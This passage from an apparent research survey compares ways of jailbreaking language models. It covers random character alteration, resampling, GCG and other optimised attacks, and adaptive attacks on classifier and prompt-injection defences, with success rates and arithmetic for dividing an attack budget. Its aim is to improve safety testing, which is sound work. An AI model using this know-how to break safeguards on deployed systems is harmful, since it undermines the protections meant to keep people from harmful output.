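| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 0 | +10 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 77% | −4 | +4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 87% | −19 | −9 |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | −1 | +4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 98% | −2 | 0 |

With the same threshold for both methods, scattered changes raised success on five of the eight models. Neither column is quite fair, though. The last column includes the judge's false alarms, which are common for altered prompts. The separate thresholds are based on a false-alarm rate of only 2% for unaltered prompts. If that rate came from greedy runs, where an unaltered prompt always gets the same reply, it is too low for 25 different replies. The results are clearer for inserted strings, which did worse than resampling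 on all eight models even when one flagged reply was enough to count as a success. They also pull down the overall average.

Whether random alteration helps also depends on the model and the request. For a single request, let p₀ be the per-attempt success rate of the unaltered prompt and p̄ the average rate over all possible alterations. By the formula for repeated attempts, the method with the higher rate is more likely to succeed within N attempts, for any N. Alteration should help when the model almost never complies with the plain request, but it can lower the success rate when the model often complies, because noise may garble a request that would have worked.

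Hughes and colleagues were mostly in the first situation. Vega and colleagues were often in the second, since SORRY-Bench includes milder requests, such as for medical or legal advice, and several of the models they tested had little safety training. On Vicuna, Mistral and Zephyr, resampling alone succeeded on at least 87% of the requests, so alteration could add little. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit this explanation, because it resisted resampling well and alteration still lowered the success rate.

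A later experiment on Llama 3.1 8B had the opposite result. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the alterations from Best-of-N on 100 HarmBench requests, with 100 attempts at each and a temperature of 1. Plain resampling broke 52 requests and altered prompts broke 89, so the model can't be the reason alteration failed in the earlier study. The later experiment used different requests, a different judge and four times as many attempts, and it altered much more of the text. More attempts can favour alteration across a set of requests, because resampling soon breaks the easy ones and then stalls on those where p₀ is close to zero. But the strength of the alterations seems the most likely explanation, since larger alterations increased the gains in the greedy experiments. Confirming this would require a test that changed only the strength.

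A tester could also combine the methods by sending each altered prompt several times. If all attempts take the same effort, resending is never better on average than using a new alteration each time. Suppose one alteration in ten works half the time and the rest never work. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, if each uses a different alteration, but only about 10% if they all use the same one, because nine times out of ten the tester will have picked one that never works.

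In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) measured how quickly repeating a prompt becomes less useful, using 100 alterations of each request and 300 replies to each alteration. The models were small (3 to 9 billion parameters), and the alterations were mostly random noise added to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, though altering characters produced the same pattern. The first few repeats were almost as useful as new alterations. Returns began to diminish after about two replies on Llama 3.1 8B, and after between 6 and 15 on three other instruction-tuned models. Repeating a prompt can therefore make sense when new alterations are hard to produce, but random changes to text take almost no effort.

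### Why altered text gets through

Vega and colleagues suggest that safety training covers requests in ordinary spelling, and that a noisy version of a request can fall outside that training while keeping the same meaning. This works only if the model can still interpret the altered request and the request does not trigger whatever makes the model refuse.

There is good evidence that models can understand noisy text. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) attributes this to the model implicitly cleaning up the text, although it does not trace the process to particular components. The clean-up is imperfect. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), random keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four benchmarks by about 9 points, close to GPT-4o's loss of 8. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost about 15 points. More recent models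 are evidently still sensitive to noisy text, though these benchmarks tested ability, not safety.

The evidence that refusal fails on unfamiliar text is more indirect. Vega and colleagues tested a version of Zephyr that its developers had trained on optimised 20-token suffixes to resist GCG. The training also protected the model against random suffixes, though less when they were short. With random suffixes of about 20 tokens, it broke on 69 percentage points fewer requests than the original model, but with five-character suffixes the difference was 23 points. This fits the idea that protection depends on how closely an input resembles the training examples. The model had also begun to refuse harmless questions with long random suffixes, so it had partly learned to refuse anything that ended in gibberish.

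*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports similar evidence from separate safety classifiers, which screen both a model's prompts and its replies. Adding more kinds of transformed text to the classifiers' training data generally made them more robust.

Biroli found that a simple linear readout of a model's internal state, taken after the model had read the altered prompt but before it had written anything, accounted for 69% of the variation in how well different alterations of the same request worked. This suggests that some alterations change how the model processes the request, and that success doesn't depend only on chance in sampling the reply. The result needs some caution, because a blind human audit found that only 14% of the replies flagged by the main judge were really harmful. Biroli repeated the analyses of two models with a stricter judge and found the same overall structure,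 with fewer successes. The readout doesn't show that the altered prompts lay outside the safety training. Testing that directly would require comparing them with the training data.

Hughes and colleagues prefer another explanation, that alterations simply add variety. Each one shifts the model's output at random, and with enough attempts some will produce a harmful reply. They found no link between the content of a request and the alterations that worked on it. Models given lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts could not identify what distinguished the two. Many successful prompts failed when sent again.

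An experiment with ordinary typing errors gives this view some support. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), typos changed the decision to refuse or comply on 27 of 294 malicious prompts, 15 towards compliance and 12 towards refusal. If noise simply switched off safety training, one might expect nearly all the changes to be towards compliance, though that depends on how many prompts the models refused without typos. An attacker doesn't need noise to favour compliance overall, because they can ignore the refusals and keep any reply that works.

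The two explanations are compatible. Weak coverage of noisy text would make the model's decision less stable, and repeated attempts would exploit that instability. The evidence that the decision is unstable is stronger than the evidence that weak coverage is the cause.

### Guarded systems and current models

Hughes and colleagues had already tested Best-of-N against some stronger defences in 2024. One target was a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking, a kind of training meant to interrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. After 10,000 attempts, the attack had succeeded on 52% of the requests, compared with 94% on an ordinary Llama model of the same size. On Cygnet, a commercial system that combined circuit breaking with undisclosed defences, standard Best-of-N succeeded on only 5%. The figure rose to 67% after the researchers wrote a special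 system prompt, so that success owed as much to human insight as to random variation.

With a classifier in front of the model, an altered prompt has to get past the classifier and still make sense to the model. Zhang and colleagues put LlamaGuard-3, an open safety classifier, in front of Llama 3.1 8B. The number of requests broken by altering characters fell from 89 to 16, and the number broken by plain resampling fell from 52 to 5. Altering characters still broke about three times as many requests as resampling.

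The results depended heavily on the classifier. In another set of runs, Zhang and colleagues cleaned up the text before screening it, for example by removing the random capitals. LlamaGuard-3 let through 26% of the successes from altered characters, and WildGuard, another open classifier, let through 88%. The clean-up had little effect, since all 100 versions of a typical request still differed from one another afterwards.

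They also tested a defence called SAGE, which asks the model to assess whether a request is safe before answering it. Against SAGE, altering characters succeeded on 3 requests and plain resampling succeeded on 7. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that altering characters helped.

Developers can build classifiers to block jailbreaks. One such system, Constitutional Classifiers, cut the jailbreak success rate on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to under 5%. The figure isn't specific to random noise, but the model belongs to the same family as one on which Best-of-N had succeeded on 78% of requests.

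Small open models without such guards remain easy to break. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) describes an attack that adds random noise to a model's internal representation of the prompt and repeats until it works. The attack soon succeeded on nearly every prompt with GLM-4-9B and Phi-4-mini, but took much longer on a few prompts with Qwen2.5-1.5B. It requires the model's weights, so it lacks one of the main advantages of random text, which can be used without them. Too much noise also turns the replies into nonsense.

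We know less about how well character noise works on the leading models of 2026. Zhang and colleagues tested open models of up to 70 billion parameters and left closed frontier models to future work. Biroli lacked the computing power to test frontier models, and the providers' terms of service did not permit such tests.

The closest evidence comes from the research organisation FAR.AI, which tested a different kind of random variation. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and drew 1,000 combinations at random. In July 2026 they tested these combinations on flagship models, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least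 one of these areas.

The search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. However, a combination that worked on 70% of the requests in every area would not have counted as universal, and the automatic judge missed about 24% of the successes that human labellers recognised. Finding no universal jailbreaks is therefore a weaker result than finding no failures. The search also relied on more human skill than character noise does, because people had invented and adapted the techniques and only the combinations were random.

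Random variation has become less effective against the best-defended models, though not across the industry. In 2024, Best-of-N got every frontier model that Hughes and colleagues tried to comply with at least half of the harmful requests after 10,000 attempts. By mid-2026, a random search with better components did not succeed, by its own standard, against the flagship models of two developers, but models from two others still failed with little effort.

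Random search also gave a good picture of where the weak models were vulnerable. Before the test began, Timm and colleagues had an experienced red-teamer choose another 500 combinations from the same techniques. Across the five areas on Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the random and expert combinations rose and fell together closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93. However, the expert's combinations were much more likely to be universal jailbreaks. Of the 500, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 12 and 26 times the random rate.

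## The case for optimised and adaptive attacks

A system can be insecure even if random variation rarely succeeds against it, because attackers look for one variation that works. Once they have it, they can use it repeatedly or publish it.

### The worst input and the typical input

Let f(x) be the probability that a system fails on input x. Random testing estimates the average of f over the inputs the tester generates, but an attacker cares about the maximum of f. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that someone who knew f could cause a failure fastest by repeatedly sending the input with the highest value. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 causes a failure half the time and the others never do. A random tester needs 20,000 attempts on average to see a failure, while someone who already has the prompt needs two.

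In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turn this into a standard for testing defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs (usually images) altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. A defence meets the worst-case standard only if no attack within stated limits can defeat it. As cryptographers have long done, they assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a design is hard to keep secret. They therefore see very little value in testing a defence only with attacks that aren't adapted to it.

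The standard is useful even when nobody is attacking. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. If a capable adversary tries hard to make the system fail and can't, that is strong evidence that it won't fail by chance either.

Real attackers may never find the worst input, which weakens the argument. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary, and Nasr and colleagues say that a defence should get no credit for making an attacker spend a day on a cluster of GPUs. This standard seems right for a public chatbot, where one skilled person can publish a jailbreak for everyone else. It is less convincing where each attacker has to start again, or where the main worry is casual misuse. In those cases, the success rate of low-effort random variation is closer to what the developer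 wants to know.

### Random steps and gradient steps

In image classification, geometry explains why random changes are bad at finding the worst input. A classifier treats an image as a point in a space of d dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel. The decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's label changes. If the boundary near an image is flat and the shortest distance to it is r, the gradient gives the direction of the shortest path, and a step of length r in that direction reaches the boundary.

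Now take a step in a random direction instead. Let n be the arrow of length 1 that points straight at the boundary, and v an arrow of length 1 in the random direction. A step of length t along v covers only t(v · n) of the distance to the boundary. If the step can go either way along v, it reaches the boundary when

t = r / |v · n|.

The squares of v's d components add up to 1. Every direction is equally likely, so the squared component along n averages 1/d, and the component itself is typically about 1/√d in size. The random step therefore has to be about √d times as long as the gradient step.

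A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. If an optimised change shifts the pixel values by an average of 0.1 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255, random noise has to shift them by about 39 levels, enough for anyone to notice, to have the same effect.

Trying more random directions hardly helps. Even the best of 100,000 would need a step about 90 times as long as r to cross the boundary. If the attacker's step can be at most ten times r, a random step of that length has less than a 1 in 10^300 chance of crossing it.

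Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the √d relationship for flat boundaries and extended it to curved ones if the curvature is small enough. They also showed that an attacker who picks m directions at random and optimises only within those needs a step about √(d/m) times as long as r. With 1% of the dimensions, the factor is only 10, so an attacker can give up most of the search space and still do far better than one who steps in a random direction.

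They checked this on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each and values of m down to 1% of d. The average distances were within 10% of the prediction. The evidence for a single random direction is weaker, because the theorem requires a flatter boundary as m gets smaller. The curvature they estimated for one network was low enough when m was about a thousandth of d, which is still around 150 directions for a 224 × 224 image. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, later derived bounds for other kinds of noise and found that these bounds predicted the behaviour of deep networks well.

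The geometry doesn't apply to language models. It matters for images because the attacker wants the picture to look unchanged, which limits the length of the step. A jailbreaker can send any text. Text also has no tiny steps, because changing one letter can replace several tokens. The factor of 388 therefore has no equivalent for language models.

### When random sampling beats an optimiser

If optimised steps are much stronger than random ones, random sampling should not find failures that an optimiser has missed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) therefore treat such failures as a sign that the optimiser is probably broken.

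1. Both methods search the same set of inputs, such as all images within a fixed distance of the original.
2. The optimiser has all the information that the random sampler has, and the gradient as well.
3. Following the gradient leads towards failures, if there are any.
4. A working optimiser should therefore find a failure wherever random sampling finds one.
5. If it doesn't, either the gradient is misleading or the optimiser is using it badly.

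Often the defence makes the gradient misleading. It may include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that a gradient from one run is wrong for the next. Or it may pass the image through so many stages of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. In each case the defence looks strong because the optimiser fails to find the inputs that fool the classifier, although they still exist.

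Athalye and colleagues got around all three. For a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it, they ran the clean-up as normal but calculated the gradient as if the clean-up had left the image unchanged. For randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For very deep computations, they rewrote the problem in different variables.

They then examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted in 2018. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and their classifiers still labelled 47% and 15% of images correctly under attack.

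Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random changes per image and comparing the methods image by image, because an average can hide cases where only the random search succeeded. Finding no such cases, however, is weak evidence that the optimised attack works. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a typical use of this check, in which 100,000 random points near each image that the main attack had failed to break produced no failures. By the √d argument, the random search would probably have found none even if there had been failures close by. A more informative check in the paper compared attacks built on a different model, without the defended model's gradients, with attacks that used those gradients. The first kind left the defended model's accuracy at 70%, and the second cut it to 45%.

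Several of the premises can fail for text. GCG and Best-of-N may not search the same set of inputs, because GCG adds a string to a request, while Best-of-N alters the letters of the request itself and so can reach failures that GCG can't. Random variation in the model's replies and errors in judging them can also favour whichever method makes more attempts.

The weakest premise is that gradients lead towards failures, since Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared GCG's gradient with random choice and concluded that gradients may add little to broad random exploration. So if random variation beats GCG on a language model, GCG may just be a weak attack on that model, and nobody need have hidden anything. Either way, GCG's failure is poor evidence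 that the model is safe.

### Failures that random testing almost never meets

Uesato and colleagues restricted their search for failures to starting conditions from the same distribution as ordinary operation. Their experiments therefore avoid the objection that optimisers find only freakish inputs that would never come up in practice. They tested AI agents in two simulations. One agent drove a car round randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over.

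When an agent hardly ever fails, there are almost no failures to learn from when searching for more. The researchers therefore used episodes from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often, to train a neural network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting condition. To test the finished agent, they drew a batch of starting conditions at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

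| Simulation | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes to find a failure, guided search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The figures are medians over five agents. The saving in time was smaller but still large. On the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure, while guided search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

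A random tester would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's whole training had used, to have a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall even once. A tester who stopped after 10,000 would have a 91% chance of seeing no failures. Random testing was also poor at choosing between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in random tests, so those tests could not rank them. Guided search picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have chosen on average.

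Guided search can also measure how often failures happen, if the tester gives less weight to failures from starting conditions the search favoured. This method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, while random testing needed 510,000.

This approach depends on the weaker versions failing in similar ways to the final one. If training removes the old weaknesses and leaves an unrelated one, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong places. A cruder method illustrates this risk. It replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, and although it usually beat random testing on the humanoid, it found no failures for one of the five agents.

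### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues applied the worst-case standard to language models in October 2025. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences use prompts to keep the model on task, some train it on known attacks, some filter text with a separate classifier, and some rely on information the attacker isn't supposed to know. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work from four families: gradients, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human red-teaming.

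The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Reinforcement learning reached 100% against circuit breaking, the defence that had held Best-of-N to 52% after 10,000 attempts, though different teams ran the two tests, so the comparison is rough. The researchers used gradients against only one defence, an optimised safety prompt called RPO, and succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning.

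The guided search was the most extensive. Like PAIR, it used a language model to write new attacks based on earlier results, but it could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 prompt-injection scenarios. The table compares it with a fixed attack template that came with the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
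| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a tester who used only that template would have given the model a perfect score.

The effect of knowing the defence is clearest for MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a dummy request and looks for suspicious actions that appear in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how MELON worked.

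Human attackers did better still. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. However, this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The study compares adaptive attacks with fixed attacks and weak optimisers, but not with random variation given an equal budget, which is the comparison that matters most for random testing. The template had one version per scenario, while the search had up to 800 attempts, so some of the gap between them must come from the extra attempts.

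Much of the success may not have depended on feedback. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, half of the successful searches needed no more than 13 queries. The attacker model produced eight candidates at a time, so those searches ended within about two rounds, before there was much feedback to learn from. The study therefore can't show how much of the success came from feedback. A fairer test would have the same model write 800 attacks without seeing any results. The defences still fail, since a single working attack is enough to break one.

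### Adaptive attacks on the models of 2026

Researchers now widely accept the principle of adaptive testing but often don't apply it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive testing a prerequisite for credible safety claims. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used optimisation, while most defences and benchmarks still relied on fixed templates.

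Fixed attacks have become a very weak test of the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks stopped working on frontier models around mid-2025. Even attacks that people wrote for a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

To find out whether the models were really secure, these Google DeepMind researchers built a stronger attacker. Sixteen AI agents, in eight teams of two, worked together to find an injection. They saw a score for every attempt, with partial credit for getting close, and shared notes and their best results. Each agent had 20 attempts per scenario, for a total of 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the target used a particular tool unrelated to the user's request, whether or not this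 did any harm. The table gives the results when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker, ran the search.

| Target | Success within 150 attempts | Success within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

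Attacker quality made a large difference even with the same number of attempts. Within 150 attempts, three weaker Gemini models failed as attackers against Gemini 4 Argon in every scenario. A developer who tested only with those models would have found no successful attacks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because a stronger model may also write better first attempts.

In another experiment, Kurakin and colleagues varied whether the agents' database of previously successful strategies could grow during the test. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 attempts when the database started and stayed empty. When it could add each successful strategy and reuse it in later scenarios, it succeeded in 95%. A weaker attacker's success rate rose from 9% to 39%. Each comparison used the same attacker and the same limit on attempts,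 so learning from earlier results clearly helped here.

The weaker attacker also did better, at 27%, with a fixed database that the researchers had built by attacking an older version of Gemini. Uesato and colleagues had used the same idea when they learned from less reliable versions of an agent. The database made almost no difference to Gemini 4 Argon's results, apparently because that model was effective without it.

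These results overstate the risk to finished products, because the researchers switched off the Gemini models' external defences. In a smaller test with those defences on, a version of the attack that used GLM-5.3 as the attacker and was limited to 25 queries broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. An earlier adaptive attack broke it in 2. The low query limit may explain much of the difference from the main results.

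Adaptive attacks don't always succeed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can search a reply for a secret the developer already knows, but it can't recognise harmful advice as simply.

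## The case for dividing the budget between sampling and optimising

A tester can combine sampling and optimising. An optimised prompt rarely works every time, so it can be worth sending more than once, and random alterations can start from a prompt that an optimiser has already improved. But the two methods share one budget, so the tester has to decide how to divide it.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, made this division the subject of their experiments. In their framework, an attack runs for T steps, each of which produces a new prompt, and the tester draws n_t replies from the prompt at step t. If step t costs C_t, each reply to its prompt costs c_t and the total budget is B, the tester looks for the T and the n_t that produce the most harmful reply, subject to

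Σ (C_t + n_t c_t) ≤ B,

where the sum runs over all T steps.

Most published attacks use nearly all their computation for either optimising or sampling. GCG normally runs 500 steps and then draws one reply, and drawing that reply takes less than 0.01% of its computation. Best-of-N does no optimising and draws one reply from each of up to 10,000 altered prompts. Very few attacks draw several replies from the same prompt.

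There are too many possible schedules to test, so Beyer and colleagues compared three simple ones. The first drew all the replies after the last step, the second spread them evenly over the whole run, and the third spread them over a block of steps near the end. With equal compute, the three did about equally well, and all did much better than drawing a single reply. The number of replies evidently matters more than when the tester draws them.

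### What an optimisation step costs

The experiments used 100 HarmBench requests and five attacks: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves jailbreak templates that people wrote), BEAST (which builds a string one token at a time), and REINFORCE-GCG (a version of GCG that also learns from a judge's scores). The targets were Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking, and a Llama 2 7B trained to return to refusing even after it had started to comply.

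Beyer and colleagues measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Running text through a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 8B has 7.5 billion parameters that count for this purpose, so a reply of 256 tokens takes 2 × 7.5 billion × 256, or about 3.8 trillion operations. A GCG step takes far more because it measures the loss for 512 candidate strings. The table lists the compute each attack used, expressed as a number of sampled replies, and the share of requests on which it succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B.

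| Attack | Cost of one step | Maximum steps | Cost of all steps | Success, 1 reply | Success, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 35 | 20 | 700 | 12% | 36% |
| BEAST | 45 | 40 | 1,800 | 21% | 52% |
| GCG | 92 | 250 | 23,000 | 32% | 65% |
| AutoDAN | 322 | 100 | 32,200 | 71% | 96% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 | 250 | 98,000 | 37% | 68% |

These ratios are approximate, and in the paper's more detailed figures a GCG step is equivalent to 87 replies instead of 92. PAIR's ratio also depends on the attacker model, here Vicuna 13B, which is larger than the target.

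A tester who has run the optimisation should almost always draw more than one reply, because fifty replies add only 0.2% to the computation of a GCG run. Across the study, drawing more replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same computation, or reached the same rate with up to 100 times less. The way to match the harm of the original attacks with the least computation was usually to stop optimising early and draw 100 to 200 replies.

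The gain came from the number of replies, not from switching to random sampling. One sampled reply succeeded about as often as one reply from greedy decoding (14% against 16%, a difference that could be due to chance). Extra replies also helped in a smaller test on Llama 3.1 70B, which used only BEAST and PAIR.

Sampling more replies also gives the judge more chances to flag one wrongly. Two people checked 400 flagged replies and agreed with the judge on only 59% of those from single-reply attacks and 54% of those that were the only flagged reply in their run. Correcting for this lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 32% to 25% with one reply, but only from 65% to 62% with fifty, because most successful runs contained several flagged replies. The correction seems to treat the judge's mistakes as independent. If the judge tends to misread every reply to a particular request, the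 true rate for fifty replies is lower than 62%.

### How much the optimisers contributed

Beyer and colleagues then sampled 50 replies to the prompt from each step of an attack and compared its success with that of the first prompt. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved their prompts. For the other attacks, much of the apparent progress came from having more chances to succeed.

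AutoDAN's templates already worked very well at the first step on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma, so optimisation could add little. Its 96% success therefore comes mostly from the human-written templates. Like GCG, REINFORCE-GCG probably works. It succeeded on 54% of requests on the hardened Llama 2 with 50 replies, whereas sampling 100 replies to the plain requests succeeded on only 4%.

On Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR's prompts were probably no better than the original requests. PAIR succeeded on 36% of the requests with 50 replies to its prompts, while plain resampling at the same temperature succeeded on 31% with ten replies and 44% with 100. PAIR did far better in tests by Vega and colleagues, but they used a different judge and did not check PAIR's successes by hand.

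Sampling complements GCG partly because of how GCG improves prompts. A reply is harmful only if the model doesn't refuse and then writes something harmful, so p is the probability that the model doesn't refuse multiplied by the probability that a reply is harmful when it doesn't. GCG mainly made refusals less common. The second probability hardly changed, except on the hardened Llama 2. A prompt that stops most refusals can therefore still produce many useless answers, and sampling more replies gives the tester more chances to get a harmful one.

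### Resampling alone against GCG

In another experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, running 250 GCG steps and then sampling one reply, as is standard, succeeded on 37% of the requests. Sampling 50 replies after the same steps raised this to 79%. Sampling 1,000 replies to the plain request, with no optimisation, succeeded on 65% and used about one twenty-third of the compute of standard GCG.

GCG with 50 replies did better than resampling but used about 23 times as much compute. The size of its lead is uncertain, because GCG with 50 replies scored 65% in the five-attack comparison, level with resampling. The resampling score also varies. In another set of runs, it was 61% at a temperature of 0.7 and 71% at a temperature of 1.

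Results on the other models show when optimisation is worthwhile. The table uses the resampling runs at temperature 0.7, which Beyer and colleagues normally used to sample replies to optimised prompts.

| Model | 1,000 plain replies | 250 GCG steps, 1 reply | 250 GCG steps, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 45% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 9% | 2% | 11% |
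| Hardened Llama 2 7B | 9% | 4% | 52% |

A tester who used only resampling or only standard GCG would have judged the hardened Llama 2 fairly safe. GCG had found prompts that sometimes worked, but sampling a single reply usually missed the failure. On the model with circuit breaking, GCG with 50 replies did barely better than 1,000 replies without GCG, and it used 23 times as much computation.

A short optimisation can also be enough. Beyer and colleagues tried a version of GCG that makes the first token of the reply as unpredictable as possible, instead of aiming for a particular compliant opening. After five steps and 50 replies, it succeeded on 64% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, against 46% for ordinary GCG. If its steps take as much compute as ordinary ones, the whole attack takes about as much as generating 510 replies, roughly half of what resampling alone needs for the same success rate.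 After 250 steps, the new version did worse than ordinary GCG with one reply (29% against 37%) but better with 50 (84% against 79%). The best optimiser may therefore depend on how many replies the tester will draw.

### A break-even rule

The formula for repeated attempts shows when resampling can match an optimised attack at the same cost. Suppose the optimised attack costs as much as N replies and breaks a share Q of the requests. If every plain request has the same per-attempt success rate p, then N plain replies break a share 1 − (1 − p)^N. Resampling does at least as well if

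p ≥ 1 − (1 − Q)^(1/N),

which is close to −ln(1 − Q)/N when N is large.

Running 250 GCG steps takes about as much compute as sampling 23,000 replies. With the same compute, resampling has a 50% chance of finding at least one failure if p, the chance that a single reply is a failure, is at least 0.69/23,000, or about 0.003% (three in every 100,000 replies). For a 79% chance, p has to be about 0.007%.

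The rule favours resampling too much because it assumes that p is the same for every request. On Llama 3.1 8B, plain resampling broke 12% of the requests with one reply per request and 44% with 100. If p had been 12% for every request, 100 replies per request would have broken nearly all of them, so many requests must have a p far below the average.

Beyer and colleagues did not draw 23,000 plain replies per request, but their results allow a rough estimate. On Llama 3.1 8B, each tenfold increase in replies added between 13 and 19 percentage points to the success rate. If that trend had continued, 23,000 replies would have broken about 80% of the requests, roughly the same as GCG with 50 replies. On the hardened Llama 2, success roughly doubled with each tenfold increase, from 2% to 4% to 9%. At that rate, 23,000 replies would have broken about 23%, far short of GCG's 52%. These extrapolations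 suggest that, with the same amount of compute, resampling can match GCG on a weakly defended model but falls well behind on at least one hardened model.

### When to stop optimising

A similar calculation shows whether one more optimisation step is worth its cost. Suppose the tester has enough budget left for n replies, a step costs as much as s replies, and the step would raise p by a fraction g. When p is small, the chance that n replies all miss is about e^(−pn), so the tester wants pn to be as large as possible. Taking the step leaves n − s replies, each with a success rate of p(1 + g). The step is therefore worthwhile if

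(1 + g)(n − s) > n, or n > s(1 + g)/g.

For GCG, s is 92. If a step raises p by 10%, it is worth taking only while the remaining budget covers more than about 1,000 replies. If it raises p by 1%, the threshold is about 9,300 replies. A tester with a small budget should therefore use all of it for sampling unless the optimiser improves prompts very quickly, but one with a large budget can optimise first.

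The tester doesn't know g in advance, and it can change from step to step. The tester can estimate it by drawing some replies at intermediate steps, but this takes many replies when p is tiny, because a few hundred may contain no failures. Beyer and colleagues used fixed schedules and suggested that, in later attacks, testers could estimate during the run whether sampling or optimising was likely to help more, and adjust the effort for each request.

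### How the accounting changes the winner

The same two attacks can look very different depending on what the tester counts. The table compares resampling with GCG on one request to Llama 3.1 8B, but the success rates cover all 100 requests.

| Measure | 1,000 plain replies | 250 GCG steps, then 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 65% | 79% |
| Computation, in replies | 1,000 | 23,050 |
| Candidate strings measured | None | 128,000 |
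| Replies to judge | 1,000 | 50 |
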